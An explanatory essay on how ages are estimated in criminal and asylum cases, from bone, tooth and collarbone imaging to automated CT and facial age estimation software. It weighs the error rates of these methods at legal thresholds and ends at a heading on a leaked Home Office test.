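# Estimating age in criminal justice and asylum: how accurate automated methods are, and the ethical risks of relying on them

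## When does an official need to estimate someone's age?

Age assessment is the official procedure a state uses to decide a person's age when reliable documents do not establish it. Courts, police forces and immigration authorities use it mostly for teenagers and young adults, because the law treats people under 18 differently from adults and, in criminal cases, often sets further age thresholds below 18. The procedure may include an estimate, in which a doctor or, increasingly, a computer program examines an X-ray, scan or photograph and gives a probable age.

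An official may need to estimate someone's age in a criminal case or an asylum claim, as two invented examples show. Police arrest a young man after a fatal stabbing. He has no papers and says he is 15. In another country, a young woman arrives by boat, asks for asylum and says she is 17. Neither can prove their age, and an official has to settle on one before deciding even where each of them will sleep that night.

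### What turns on the answer

A suspect's age may decide whether a court can convict him at all. The law treats a child below the minimum age of criminal responsibility as incapable of committing a crime. According to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 24* (2019), the most common minimum in the world is 14, and the committee urges states to go no lower. The committee also calls for a separate child justice system, with its own rules and institutions, for everyone who was under 18 at the time of the offence. If police catch a 17-year-old two years after a crime, the court therefore needs to know how old he was on the day of the crime.

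In Türkiye, a single birthday can make a large difference to a young person's sentence. Article 31 of the Turkish Penal Code, in the English text published by the Council of Europe, sets thresholds at 12, 15 and 18. Parliament kept those ages in August 2026 but raised the sentences attached to them. The table gives the new terms as reported in Bianet's *Parliament passes law increasing prison terms for minors* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament passes major juvenile justice reforms* (2026). Aggravated life imprisonment is the heaviest sentence in Turkish law.

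| Age at the time of the offence | Criminal responsibility | Sentence where an adult would get aggravated life | Offences that carry no life sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | None; protective measures only | None | None |
| 12 to 14 | Only if the child understood the act and could control it | 13 to 18 years | Half the adult term, at most 9 years |
| 15 to 17 | Yes | 19 to 27 years, or in some cases the adult sentence | Two-thirds of the adult term, at most 15 years |
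| 18 and over | Yes | Aggravated life | The full term |

Suppose the stabbing happened in Türkiye and would earn an adult aggravated life. If the court puts the young man at 14 and finds that he knew what he was doing, he faces 13 to 18 years. If it believes him and puts him at 15, he faces at least 19 years and perhaps life, since judges may now withhold the age reduction from 15-to-17-year-olds in serious cases of intentional killing or injury. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *HRW says Turkey’s child sentencing law violates global standards* (2026) notes that a judge may also apply the older group's rules to a responsible child of 12 to 14, with terms of up to 27 years. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, condemned the prospect of life sentences for child offenders, as Global Issues' *Türkiye’s changes to child detention ‘raise serious human rights concerns’* (2026) reported. In a murder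 case, only defendants aged 18 or over used to face life, but now an estimate that puts a defendant at 15 rather than 14 can also expose him to it.

Sweden has also changed its threshold, though only temporarily. For five years from 10 September 2026, courts can punish a child for a serious offence from the age of 14 instead of 15, according to a Riksdag committee report. The government had wanted 13, but most of the 126 bodies it consulted objected, including the police and the prison service, according to CTV News' *Swedish parliament cuts age of criminal responsibility to 14*. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i brottsbalken* (2026), an amending act, restores 15 for all offences from 10 September 2031 but keeps the earlier rule for crimes committed before then. A Swedish court in 2032 may therefore need to know whether a defendant had turned 14 by the date of an alleged offence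 in 2030. The same reform ended the sentence discount for young adults, so a defendant found to have been 18 at the time of the offence no longer gets one.

The stakes are higher still in a few countries, where the law allows the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. The UN committee holds that a court without conclusive proof of age must give the defendant the benefit of the doubt and may not impose the death penalty.

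For the young woman, the age that matters is nearly always 18. Many countries house a child who arrives alone with a foster family or in a children's home, appoint a guardian to act for her, and limit their own power to detain or deport her. An adult with the same story goes to an adult centre and argues her own case. *The Use of Age Assessment in the Context of Child Migration* (Mishori, 2019) lists protections that a minor in the United States loses when officials decide that he or she is an adult: a non-adversarial asylum procedure, limits on the length of detention, and help in rejoining parents or other relatives. Other ages can matter too. *Adult Age Threshold Estimation Using Radiographic Evaluation of Wrist–Hand Skeletal Maturation* (Bianchi, Focardi and colleagues, 2026) names 16 and 21, along with 18, as thresholds that forensic doctors have to place people above or below.

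### Why the papers are missing

Most people prove their age with a birth certificate or passport. Some have never had either, because nobody registered their birth. Others lost their papers on the way or left too quickly to collect them. Still others travelled on a borrowed or forged passport with someone else's date of birth, and an official who has seen it may disbelieve everything they say afterwards.

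Some people also honestly do not know their exact age. Where families do not mark birthdays, a child may know only the season of her birth, or that she is two years younger than a cousin. Converting between calendars can add to the uncertainty. Someone who knows only that she was born in 1387, in the solar calendar long used in Afghanistan, was born between March 2008 and March 2009, so in December 2026 she could be 17 or 18. When registrars know only the year of birth, they often record 1 January, which makes nearly everyone registered this way older on paper than they are.

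The UN committee wants officials to seek all available documents and testimony before anyone physically examines a person to estimate their age. Officials should accept documents such as a notification of birth, a baptismal record or a school report, and treat them as genuine unless there is proof to the contrary. They should also let parents testify, as well as teachers and religious or community leaders who know the child's age. Mishori adds that relatives in the home country can sometimes find an official record. These inquiries take time and a willing official, and they may produce nothing for someone whose village was deserted during a war.

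### Chronological age, biological age and what an assessment adds

The law uses chronological age, the time since birth. A scan or photograph shows biological age, which is how far the body has matured or aged. The two match closely enough to tell a child of 6 from a man of 30, but less closely in the late teens, when one 17-year-old has finished growing and another has not. Genes, nutrition and illness all affect how fast the body matures and ages. Estimating someone's age means inferring chronological age from biological age, so the result would have some error even if the doctor or program read the image perfectly.

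Laws often use age as a stand-in for maturity, though Mishori acknowledges that chronological age alone indicates little about a young person's maturity or ability to cope in a new place. Legislatures rely on age because a date of birth, where there is one, is easy to apply and hard to dispute. Some laws also require officials to consider maturity directly. Turkish courts must decide whether a 13-year-old understood what he did, and under the August 2026 law Turkish prisons separate children in custody by physical development, among other criteria. But a judge who needs to know whether a boy has turned 15 cannot rely on a finding that he is mature for his age.

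An age estimate is a number or range that comes from one kind of evidence, and it is only one part of an age assessment. The assessment is the official procedure in which someone weighs that evidence against documents, testimony and the person's own account, then makes a decision with legal force. The UN committee describes an examination of both physical and psychological development by paediatricians or other specialists, with interviews in a language the child understands, and asks states not to rely on medical methods alone.

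Officials estimate age by studying documents and interviewing the young person, and social workers may observe them over a longer period. Doctors measure height and weight and sometimes examine sexual development. Radiologists and dentists examine X-rays of the teeth, collarbone, hand and wrist; CT scans of the collarbone; and MRI scans of the knee or hand. Software now analyzes some of these images too. The newest method is facial age estimation, which predicts age from a photograph without identifying the person.

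### Two errors, and who bears them

Near a threshold, a mistake can go in either direction. If officials take a 17-year-old for 18, they class a minor as an adult. Mishori describes a boy this happened to after he fled gang violence in Honduras. The US Border Patrol caught him in Texas and detained him in Arizona. He told the staff his age, but they accused him of lying and put him in an adult facility, where other detainees threatened and harassed him over a five-dollar phone card. When he protested again, they told him to prove his age and took him for a dental examination. It put him at 16 or 17, and he was out of the adult facility soon after. Mishori comments that the examination had a margin of error of two years and could just as easily have kept him there.

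Officials can also make the opposite error and class an adult as a minor. The adult usually benefits, and the harm falls on others. A 23-year-old man placed in a children's home shares a corridor, and perhaps a classroom, with 14-year-olds, and the staff do not know they need to watch him. In a criminal court, the same error gives an adult a shorter sentence than the law prescribes, or no sentence at all.

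Forensic practitioners consider it more dangerous to class a minor as an adult than an adult as a minor. *Does Lower Regression Error Mean Stronger Forensic Evidence?* (Doğan, Parlak and colleagues, 2026) describes international guidance as deliberately accepting more of the second error to avoid the first. This ranking seems right in most cases. A child in an adult prison can do little to protect himself, whereas staff in a children's home who doubt a resident's age can separate him from the others and ask for a new assessment. Classing an adult as a minor can still do serious harm, since one adult in a children's home can endanger several children at once. The balance also depends on the legal question. At the Turkish threshold of 12, an error does not send anyone to an adult prison, but an 11-year-old mistaken for 12 can face a prosecution that the law forbids.

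### How to count the errors

Developers and researchers usually sum up an age-estimation method in one figure, the mean absolute error (MAE). To calculate it, take the gap between estimated and true age for each person, ignore whether the estimate was too high or too low, and average the gaps:

MAE = (sum of |estimated age − true age|) ÷ number of people

A court or border officer needs two other figures, the share of minors the method classes as adults and the share of adults it classes as minors. The table shows all three figures for ten invented people, with a threshold of 18.

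| Person | True age | Estimated age | Gap in years | Result at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.5 | 15.5 | 1.0 | Correct |
| B | 16.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 | Correct |
| C | 17.0 | 18.5 | 1.5 | Minor classed as adult |
| D | 17.5 | 17.0 | 0.5 | Correct |
| E | 18.5 | 17.5 | 1.0 | Adult classed as minor |
| F | 19.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 | Correct |
| G | 20.0 | 17.5 | 2.5 | Adult classed as minor |
| H | 22.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 | Correct |
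| I | 24.0 | 26.0 | 2.0 | Correct |
| J | 27.0 | 23.5 | 3.5 | Correct |

The gaps add up to 15 years across ten people, so the MAE is 1.5 years. The method classes one of the four minors, C, as an adult (25%) and two of the six adults, E and G, as minors (33%). Five people in the table have an estimate of 18 or more and one of them is a minor, so somebody could truthfully report that only 20% of the people classed as adults were children. That 20% has a different denominator from the 25%, and it changes with the mix of people assessed even if the method stays the same.

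The largest error in the table, three and a half years for J, doesn't affect the decision, because J's true and estimated ages are both those of an adult. If the method had been exactly right about I and J, the MAE would have dropped from 1.5 years to 0.95, but no decision would have changed. If D's estimate were 18.0 instead of 17.0, it would still be off by half a year and the MAE would be the same, but the method would class two of the four minors as adults instead of one.

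Doğan and colleagues used dental X-rays of 1,384 children in Türkiye, aged 8 to 15, to train several computer models, keeping 277 of the children aside for testing. One model, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees), had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.55 years. The Willems method, an older technique that uses fixed tables to convert tooth development into an age, had an MAE of 0.65 years. A court choosing between the two by MAE would have picked the random forest, even though it estimated that all 29 of the 15-year-olds in the test group were under 15. The Willems method classified 23 of the 29 correctly, but it also classified 11 of the 248 younger children as 15 or over. The researchers call their results at 15 exploratory, because nobody in the sample was 16 or older and models of this kind tend to pull their estimates towards the middle of the ages they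 were trained on.

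## How is age estimated from bones and teeth?

Bones and teeth develop through the same stages in the same order in almost everyone, so a doctor can estimate age from the stage a person has reached. Most bones lengthen at a growth plate, a layer of cartilage between the shaft and the bony tip. During the teens, the cartilage turns to bone, or ossifies, and the tip fuses to the shaft. A tooth forms from the crown to the roots and is complete when the root tips close. Different bones and teeth finish developing at different ages, so doctors look for one that is still changing around the relevant legal age.

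### What matures, and when

The hand and wrist have many growth plates that are easy to X-ray. The last to close are at the wrist ends of the two forearm bones. Bianchi and colleagues cite one study in which most of the hand's growth plates closed between 16 and 19, slightly later in boys, and another in which some girls had finished at 15. Once all the plates have closed, they can't be used to narrow down age any further. In a Turkish study they also review, all 51 people aged 17, 18 or 19 had a bone age of 19.

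The third molars, or wisdom teeth, are usually the only teeth still forming in the late teens, and they can keep developing into the mid-twenties, according to *Diagnostic performance of Demirjian's third molar maturation stages G, G1, and H* (Balla, Nagarakanti and colleagues, 2026). Some people never develop wisdom teeth.

The knee is a newer option for estimating age, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows its growth plates without X-rays. In the studies reviewed in *Forensic Diagnostics of the Skeletal Age in the Living* (Wittschieber, Hahnemann and Mentzel, 2024), the most mature stage at the lower end of the thigh bone appeared only in people over 18, for both sexes. At the upper end of the shin bone, this was true only for males. Sweden's forensic agency already includes the knee in its statistical model, according to *Developmental asymmetry of the clavicles and third molars*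 (Heldring, Rezaie and Kvist, 2025).

The collarbone is the last to finish developing. Its inner end, where it meets the breastbone, typically fuses between 16 and 21 and is fully fused by 30, according to *Combining medial clavicular epiphysis ossification and clavicle length on conventional radiography* (2026). Forensic doctors rely on it to judge whether someone has reached 18 or 21, because the hand bones and wisdom teeth can both finish developing before 18.

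### From image to stage, and from stage to age

Doctors usually compare a hand X-ray with the pictures in an atlas, which Greulich and Pyle compiled from X-rays of well-off children in Cleveland in the 1930s, and look for the one it matches. Suppose the hand of the suspect in the stabbing case meets the standard for a boy of 15 but not the next one, for 15 and a half. His skeletal age is then 15. To convert that into a chronological age, the doctor needs a reference sample, a group of people of known age whose hands have been read in the same way. In the Italian sample that Wittschieber and colleagues use, boys with a skeletal age of 15 were between 13.8 and 16.3 years old, with a median of 15.1. The X-ray therefore fits the suspect's own account, but also a boy of 16 or a boy of 13, whom a German court could not convict.

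Some doctors score selected bones one by one instead, most often with the Tanner-Whitehouse method. This takes longer and, according to Wittschieber and colleagues, is not significantly more accurate.

For teeth, the most common system has eight stages, A to H, which the dentist Arto Demirjian and his colleagues introduced in 1973. Stages A to D follow the crown from its first calcified points to completion, and E to H follow the root. At stage G the walls of the root canals are parallel but the root tips are still partly open, and by stage H the tips have closed. Other methods, such as Cameriere's, use a formula to estimate age from measurements of the open root tips. Vila-Blanco, Varas-Quintana and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic overview of dental methods for age assessment in living individuals*, reviewed 286 studies and found that Demirjian's method tended to overestimate age and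 Cameriere's to underestimate it. They found neither tendency in automatic methods that use deep learning, but only 17 studies had tested any.

Radiologists use computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays, to sort collarbones into five stages. The table shows the mean age at each stage in the first study to use the current system, as reported in *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (Venema, De Luca and colleagues, 2026).

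| Stage | Inner end of the collarbone | Mean age, males | Mean age, females |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tip has not yet ossified | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| 2 | Tip has ossified but is still separate from the shaft | 17.8 | 16.3 |
| 3 | Tip and shaft have partly fused | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| 4 | Fusion is complete, with a visible scar | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| 5 | Fusion is complete and the scar has gone | 31.8 | 30.9 |

Stages 2 and 3 each have three sub-stages (a, b and c), which depend on how large the tip has grown or how much of the gap has closed.

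A mean age is of limited use to a court that wants to know whether someone could still be a minor. Forensic doctors instead use the minimum-age concept, which relies on the lowest age compatible with the findings, in practice the age of the youngest person in the reference sample at the same stage. *Forensic Age Estimation* (Schmeling, Dettmeyer and colleagues, 2016) gives a minimum of 19 years for collarbone stage 3c and 21 for stage 4.

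These minimums depend on who was in the sample, and a new study can find someone younger. Vamberszky and Uhl (2024), in *Forensic age estimation of adolescents using computed tomography of the clavicles*, examined chest scans of 203 men aged 18 to 25 at a German hospital. Only one of the 71 men under 21 had reached stage 4. He was a very muscular lumberjack aged 20 years and 10 months, with stage 4 on one side and 3c on the other. Forensic doctors normally go by the more mature side, which would have put him over 21. Vamberszky and Uhl conclude that both sides should reach stage 4 before someone is judged to be over 21.

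A more serious dispute concerns the age of 18. An Australian and a Thai study reported stages 3c and 4 in people under that age. Wittschieber and colleagues reject both studies, mainly because they think the examiners misread collarbones of unusual shape, and they note that German courts have not found the studies reliable either. It is fair to exclude such cases from a reference sample, but an inexperienced doctor could make the same mistake when reading a scan to estimate someone's age. Irregular collarbones are also fairly common. Vamberszky and Uhl excluded 28 of the 285 men they screened because the stages could not describe the shape of either collarbone.

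### The AGFAD sequence

Forensic doctors combine these examinations in the order recommended by the Study Group on Forensic Age Diagnostics (AGFAD, from its German initials). The German Society of Legal Medicine founded the group in 2000, and by 2016 it had members in 18 countries. Its 2008 recommendations remain the gold standard, according to *Studying eruption patterns of mandibular third molars for forensic age assessment* (2024). Where the law allows X-rays for this purpose, the sequence is as follows.

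1. A doctor takes a medical history and examines the person's height, weight, build and signs of sexual maturity. The main aim is to find illnesses that speed up development, such as an overactive thyroid, because they could make a child's bones look older. Schmeling and colleagues report that in about 1% of cases the findings rule out an estimate altogether.
2. The person has an X-ray of the left hand and a panoramic X-ray of the jaws. If the hand is still developing, the person is very probably a minor.
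3. If the hand has finished developing, the person has a CT scan of the collarbones. This involves far more radiation than a hand X-ray, so the group reserves it for people whose hands can no longer settle the question. It asks for slices no more than a millimetre thick and for two experts to read them, according to *Standards of practice in forensic age estimation with CT* (2023).
4. A coordinating expert combines the results into one report.

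Schmeling and colleagues describe a young man from Somalia who said he was 17 and a half and showed no sign of a developmental disorder. His hand bones were fully developed, which gave a minimum age of 16.1 years. His wisdom teeth were also fully developed, for a minimum of 17.3, and both collarbones were at stage 3a, for a minimum of 16.4. He could not be younger than any of these minimums, so his overall minimum age was the highest, 17.3. His most likely age was 19.5, the median for his collarbone stage, and his maximum was 22.3. A court using the most likely age would have treated him as an adult, but Schmeling and colleagues used the minimum and concluded that he might be a minor and that his stated age was compatible with the findings.

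Combining methods should make age estimates more accurate, but it is hard to say by how much. Schmeling and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that nobody had examined all of these features in the same group of people, so they could not calculate the error of the combined estimate.

### How often hands and wisdom teeth give the wrong answer at 18

Bianchi and colleagues gathered 23 studies of hand and wrist methods, with 11,425 participants in 15 countries. Only five studies had enough data to pool at the threshold of 18. Across those five, the methods classed about 14% of minors as adults and about 30% of adults as minors. The results varied so much between studies that the researchers would expect a new study to find anywhere from 6% to 23% of minors classed as adults, and from 0% to 65% of adults classed as minors.

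The 14% figure is probably too low for the people who undergo age assessment. Many of the studies included young children, and any method can correctly classify a 7-year-old as under 18. Including these children lowers the share of minors classed as adults. Bianchi and colleagues argue that only samples of people aged roughly 15 to 21 can give a fair figure, and they rate the certainty of the existing evidence as very low.

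The low mean absolute error (MAE) reported for the hand, 0.54 years, comes from three Italian studies of hospital patients, very few of whom were over 18. It mostly measures accuracy in children whose hands are still growing, so it is little help in judging whether the methods can tell a 17-year-old from a 20-year-old once the hand has stopped growing.

Balla and colleagues studied wisdom teeth in panoramic X-rays of 599 South Indians aged 14 to 21 from orthodontic clinics. They tested three rules for classifying someone as an adult: the lower left wisdom tooth had reached stage G, stage H, or G1, a stage that other researchers had added between G and H. The percentages in the table were calculated from their counts.

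| Rule for "adult" | Male minors classed as adults | Female minors classed as adults | Male adults classed as minors | Female adults classed as minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage G or beyond | 34 of 160 (21%) | 31 of 159 (19%) | 4 of 120 (3%) | 14 of 160 (9%) |
| Stage G1 or beyond | 33 of 160 (21%) | 26 of 159 (16%) | 7 of 120 (6%) | 18 of 160 (11%) |
| Stage H | 24 of 160 (15%) | 13 of 159 (8%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 42 of 160 (26%) |

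Even the strictest rule, which requires fully closed roots, classed 15% of the boys as adults. Half of the boys were 14 or 15, ages at which closed roots are rare, so the rule probably classed a much larger share of the 17-year-olds as adults. Alissa, Pinnschmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Chronological age estimation based on dental mineralization for Syrian population*, likewise warn that stage H does not rule out an age under 18. The extra stage helped little, and two examiners who read the same X-rays agreed on it less often than on stages G or H.

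### A program that reads collarbones

The system that Venema and colleagues published in March 2026 estimates age directly from a CT scan, without using the stages. It works in four steps.

The program first finds the collarbones. It keeps every point in the scan above a set density, which removes the soft tissue and leaves the skeleton, and then separates the skeleton into connected pieces. It measures the size and shape of each piece, including its volume, its length relative to its width, and how spherical it is. A random forest, the type of model used in the Turkish dental study, uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the piece is a collarbone. The program also applies simple anatomical rules, such as requiring the two collarbones to lie close together and on opposite sides of the body. In a test on 413 bones, it identified all 54 collarbones and did not mistake any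 other bone for one. It then cuts out a cube, 2.5 cm on each side, around the inner end of each collarbone and divides it into slices half a millimetre apart.

Most of the slices contain little information about age, so the second step is to choose the best ones. The team trained a preliminary neural network, a model that learns from examples which image features go with which ages, on five evenly spaced slices. They then used a technique called Integrated Gradients to measure how much each slice contributed to the network's estimate. The program averages the positions of the five slices, giving more weight to those that contributed more:

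c = (S₁P₁ + S₂P₂ + … + S₅P₅) ÷ (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₅)

P is the position of a slice, S is its contribution and c is the position the program chooses. If only the slices at positions 20 and 30 contributed, and the second contributed three times as much as the first, c would be 27.5. The program takes the slice at c and another 5 mm further on, in both a front view and a horizontal cross-section, which makes four images for each collarbone. Adding a side view did not improve the results.

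In the third step, a larger network estimates age from the four images. Each image goes through its own copy of ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs, which turns it into 1,000 numbers. Further layers combine the resulting 4,000 numbers and reduce them to 1,000, then 250, and finally one, the estimated age. The team had few scans to train on, so they added examples by shifting the chosen slices slightly. In one set of trials, this reduced the MAE from 1.66 to 1.49 years, more than any other single change they made.

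Finally, the program averages the estimates from the two collarbones. This reduced the MAE from 1.43 to 1.34 years in the group that the team used to choose between designs. For one person in the test group, aged 18.58, the right collarbone gave 18.78 and the left 18.38, so the average was almost exactly right, but most results were much less precise. The program also produces a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true age in a stated share of cases.

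### How good is an average error of 1.55 years?

Venema and colleagues used CT scans of 1,158 people aged 14 to 25 from the New Mexico Decedent Image Database, a public collection of scans of people who have died. They trained the program on 742 people, used 184 to choose between designs and tested it on the remaining 232. In that test, its estimates were off by an average of 1.55 years (the mean absolute error, or MAE).

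They compare this with an MAE of about 1.9 years for human experts, but no expert read these 232 scans. The expert figures, 1.84 and 1.94 years, come from two earlier studies of other people, aged up to 30. Their ages were probably harder to estimate, because the collarbone changes slowly in the late twenties. The program may well be better than experts, but this comparison isn't enough to show it. The evidence that it improves on older software is stronger. The team built its own version of an earlier type of network, tested both on the same scans and found that the new program's error was 0.46 years smaller on average.

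Venema and colleagues report an R² of 0.57, which means the program's squared errors add up to 43% of what they would be if someone guessed the test group's average age for every person in it. That guess would have a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) only about one and a half times as large as the program's.

An average can also hide very large errors. Wesp and colleagues (2024), in *Radiological age assessment based on clavicle ossification in CT*, trained an earlier program on scans of 1,935 living patients and tested it on 300 more. Its MAE was 1.65 years, compared with 1.84 for an optimistic estimate of human performance. But its worst error was 7.3 years for males and 6.4 for females, while the worst human errors were 3.8 and 3.4. The researchers suggest that unusual anatomy or disease could explain the program's largest errors. A trained radiologist should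 notice an irregular collarbone and decline to assign a stage, but a program without a check for such cases still returns an age.

The New Mexico data have further limits. Dead people lie still, may be in a different position from living patients, and have different soft tissue. Venema and colleagues acknowledge that the program needs testing on living people before doctors use it in real cases. Men made up 73% of the sample, and only 38 people in the test group were minors. The program also tended to overestimate the age of younger people and underestimate that of older ones, which makes it more likely to classify minors as adults at a threshold of 18. The team tried to correct these errors by adding extra training examples at the ages with the fewest scans. This improved the results for the youngest and oldest people but made them worse between 17 and 25, so the team went back to the uneven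 data.

They justify this by saying that few minors should reach this step, because the hand X-ray identifies most of them first. I'm more concerned than they are about the minors who do reach it.

Minors whose hand bones finish developing early probably also have collarbones that are more developed than is typical at their age, because different parts of the skeleton tend to mature at related speeds. The program is most likely to overestimate the age of these minors.

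The team also has a financial interest in the result. Two members sit on the board of Panacea Cooperative Research, a Spanish company that is adding the method to its commercial software, Skeleton-ID. All the team's members have a patent application pending with the company and two universities. Other researchers can check the work, though, because the scans are public and the team has published the case numbers it used.

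### Which errors software can remove

Software gives the same answer every time it processes the same image, while doctors often disagree. In a Chinese study that Bianchi and colleagues include, four experts used the same scoring method on hand X-rays, and the share of minors each classed as adults ranged from 3% to 17%. In a Turkish study of 700 young people, examiners agreed well about boys' hands (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about girls' (0.40). A program can also estimate age on a continuous scale, instead of assigning each collarbone to one of a few stages. However, a program that misreads a certain kind of image will misread it every time. In 2024 Wittschieber and colleagues still advised against using computer-assisted systems in expert opinions on age.

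No program can remove the error that arises because people of the same age mature at different rates. Imagine four people whose collarbones look identical on a scan but who are 17, 18, 20 and 21 years old. A program that sees only the scan has to give all four the same age. If it says 19, it is wrong by two years, one year, one year and two years, an average of 1.5. No other answer has a lower average error. In general, the best a program can do is give each person the median age of everyone whose image looks the same:

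lowest possible MAE = average of |true age − median age of people with the same image|

Nobody knows exactly where this limit lies for the collarbone, but its development varies a lot. Heldring and colleagues examined CT scans of 399 people aged 17 to 25 and found that some men were still at stage 1 at age 21. The left and right collarbones were at different stages in 23% of the men and 20% of the women. A single radiologist read the scans, so some of those differences may be reading errors. Still, if collarbones can develop at different speeds within one person, they can also do so in different people of the same age.

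More training data can bring a program's error closer to the lowest possible from a collarbone scan, but reducing it further takes new information, such as an X-ray of the wisdom teeth. Adding the X-ray helps less when a person's teeth and bones are both more developed than usual for their age, because both images then lead to an overestimate.

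## How is age estimated from a face, and how accurate is it?

Facial age estimation needs only an ordinary photograph and usually takes less than a second. It is much cheaper than a CT scan and involves no radiation. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that Instagram, PlayStation and OnlyFans already use it to check users' ages, and that shops have tried it at self-checkouts. The software has to learn what people of each age look like because a face, unlike a wisdom tooth or a collarbone, does not go through a short series of stages that a doctor can look up in a table.

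### From photograph to estimated age

The software converts a photograph of a face into numbers that describe the face, then turns those numbers into an estimated age or a range of ages. A neural network, like the one that estimates age from collarbones, does both steps. It learns from photographs of people of known age, and its developers don't program it to look for wrinkles or measure the jaw.

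In training, the network estimates the age of the person in each photograph. The training program compares the estimate with the true age and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to bring the two closer, then repeats this over a great many photographs. Developers often measure the remaining gap as an average squared error:

training error = average of (estimated age − true age)²

As with identical collarbones, the network has to give people who look alike the same estimate, and this error is lowest when that estimate is the average of their ages. If the training photographs include ten young men with very similar faces, two aged 17 and eight aged 21, the best estimate for all ten is 20.2, so the network would also put a new 17-year-old with that kind of face at about 20. If eight had been 17 and two 21, the estimate would have been 17.8. The estimate therefore depends on the mix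 of ages in the training photographs as well as on the face, and a network trained on few photographs of teenagers is likely to overestimate their ages.

In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) built a small research model by taking a network that already recognized objects in ordinary photographs and training it further on 4,113 faces. They randomly rotated, shifted, mirrored and brightened the images so that the model would not rely on how a photograph happened to be framed. They trained it to predict apparent age, the average guess of about 38 people who saw each photograph, rather than true age. The model tended to overestimate the ages of people up to about 30 and underestimate the ages of older people.

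Its average error was about 8 years, which is very large by commercial standards, but the experiment is useful because the team varied the amount of training data. Using all the photographs instead of 5% of them reduced the average error of one version from 11.2 to 8.3 years. The part of the uncertainty that came from people disagreeing about how old a face looks stayed at about 4.2 years throughout, so here too more data helps only up to a point.

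### How it differs from facial recognition

Age estimation needs only one photograph, which the operator can delete afterwards. Developers train it on photographs labelled by age. Facial recognition compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, so it needs a stored image, and developers train it on pairs of photographs labelled by identity.

Facial recognition is now barely affected by lighting, expression or the angle of the head, but age estimation still is, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested age estimation programs on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000 in almost the same pose. From one day's photograph to the next, the estimates changed by an average of about one year with the steadiest program and about three years with the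 least steady. The programs also tended to overestimate his age by several years, and the researchers do not know why. In a one-minute phone video of one of the researchers, the estimates varied even while he sat nearly still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned.

Two photographs of the same person, taken moments apart, can give different ages. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide to the UK's plans, calls the technique "repeatable", which is true if an officer runs the same photograph twice. Taking several photographs should help. In *Performance of Automated Age Estimation Algorithms*, Ngan and Grother (2014) found that the average error fell by about a year when programs had four police photographs of a person instead of one.

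### How NIST tests the software

Most of the independent evidence on accuracy comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Developers anywhere in the world can submit software for free at any time. NIST runs it on its own computers without examining how it works, and publishes the results. By August 2025, NIST had received 33 programs from 20 developers. Most of the developers were companies, including Cognitec, the German firm that the Home Office has since chosen as its supplier. NIST does not certify the software or set a minimum standard, and some of the programs are prototypes that may differ from what a company sells.

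The test uses about 11 million photographs, which four kinds of US government office had already taken for their own purposes.

| Photographs | Number | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | At US consulates in Mexico; most are live captures, some are photographs of printed photographs |
| Police | 1.5 million | After arrest, with standard equipment |
| Immigration office | 1.1 million | During interviews, with dedicated lighting, a plain background and no glasses |
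| Border | 2.7 million | With a webcam that an officer points at a traveller, under time pressure |

NIST calculates each program's mean absolute error (MAE), overall and for particular ages. It also reports the share of people of a given age whom the program estimates to be at or above a chosen cut-off, and breaks results down by sex and region of birth. Some developers also submit a version that only classifies whether someone is over a given age. Hanaoka and colleagues found that these versions did no better than comparing an ordinary age estimate with the cut-off.

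Another measure is how often a program fails to return an age, which most programs almost never do, even on the border photographs. That is convenient for a shop, but an officer with a blurred or badly lit photograph will usually get an age and no warning. Hanaoka and colleagues note that a neural network can process any grid of pixels, whatever it shows.

### How much the software has improved

In NIST's first test, in 2014, the best program, from Cognitec, had an MAE of 4.3 years on the Mexican visa photographs and estimated 67% of people's ages to within five years. When NIST repeated the test on the same photographs in 2024, Hanaoka and colleagues reported that the best MAE had fallen to 3.1 years. The Home Office and POST both still gave that figure in 2026, although in the August 2025 results a program from Regula had reached 2.6 years, and Cognitec and Idemia had each reached 2.7.

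These are averages, and the improvement is uneven. None of the 33 newer programs gave a closer estimate than the 2014 winner on more than about two-thirds of the photographs.

The Home Office puts the error of the top systems at about 2.5 years for ages around 18. NIST's 2025 results for 17-year-olds in visa photographs are slightly better, at 2.2 years for both Regula and Yoti, a British company. Regula's error grew steadily through childhood, from about half a year for one-year-olds to just over one year for ten-year-olds. Average error continues to rise in adulthood, although POST describes accuracy as lowest at around 16 to 18. On the immigration office photographs, Cognitec's mean absolute error was about 2 years at ages 14 to 17, close to 3 at 18 to 30 and about 4 at 51 to 80. Teenagers of 16 and 17 are a problem because they are so close to 18 that even a below-average error can put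 them on the wrong side of it.

Companies can report lower errors than NIST finds. According to POST, Yoti reports an MAE of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. NIST found an MAE of between 1.8 and 2.2 years for each of those ages when it tested Yoti's July 2025 version on the visa photographs. The photographs may explain much of the difference, and Yoti has since submitted a newer version. NIST's figures are still a better guide to how a program will perform at a border, because the company did not choose the photographs.

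In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors were falling among the newest entries, from Dermalog, Innovatrics, Cognitec and Entrust. In September, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) noted that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the people in the photographs, the resolution and the cut-off. A program that ranks first on visa photographs from Mexico may therefore not be the best choice for 17-year-olds at Dover.

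### The leaked Home Office test

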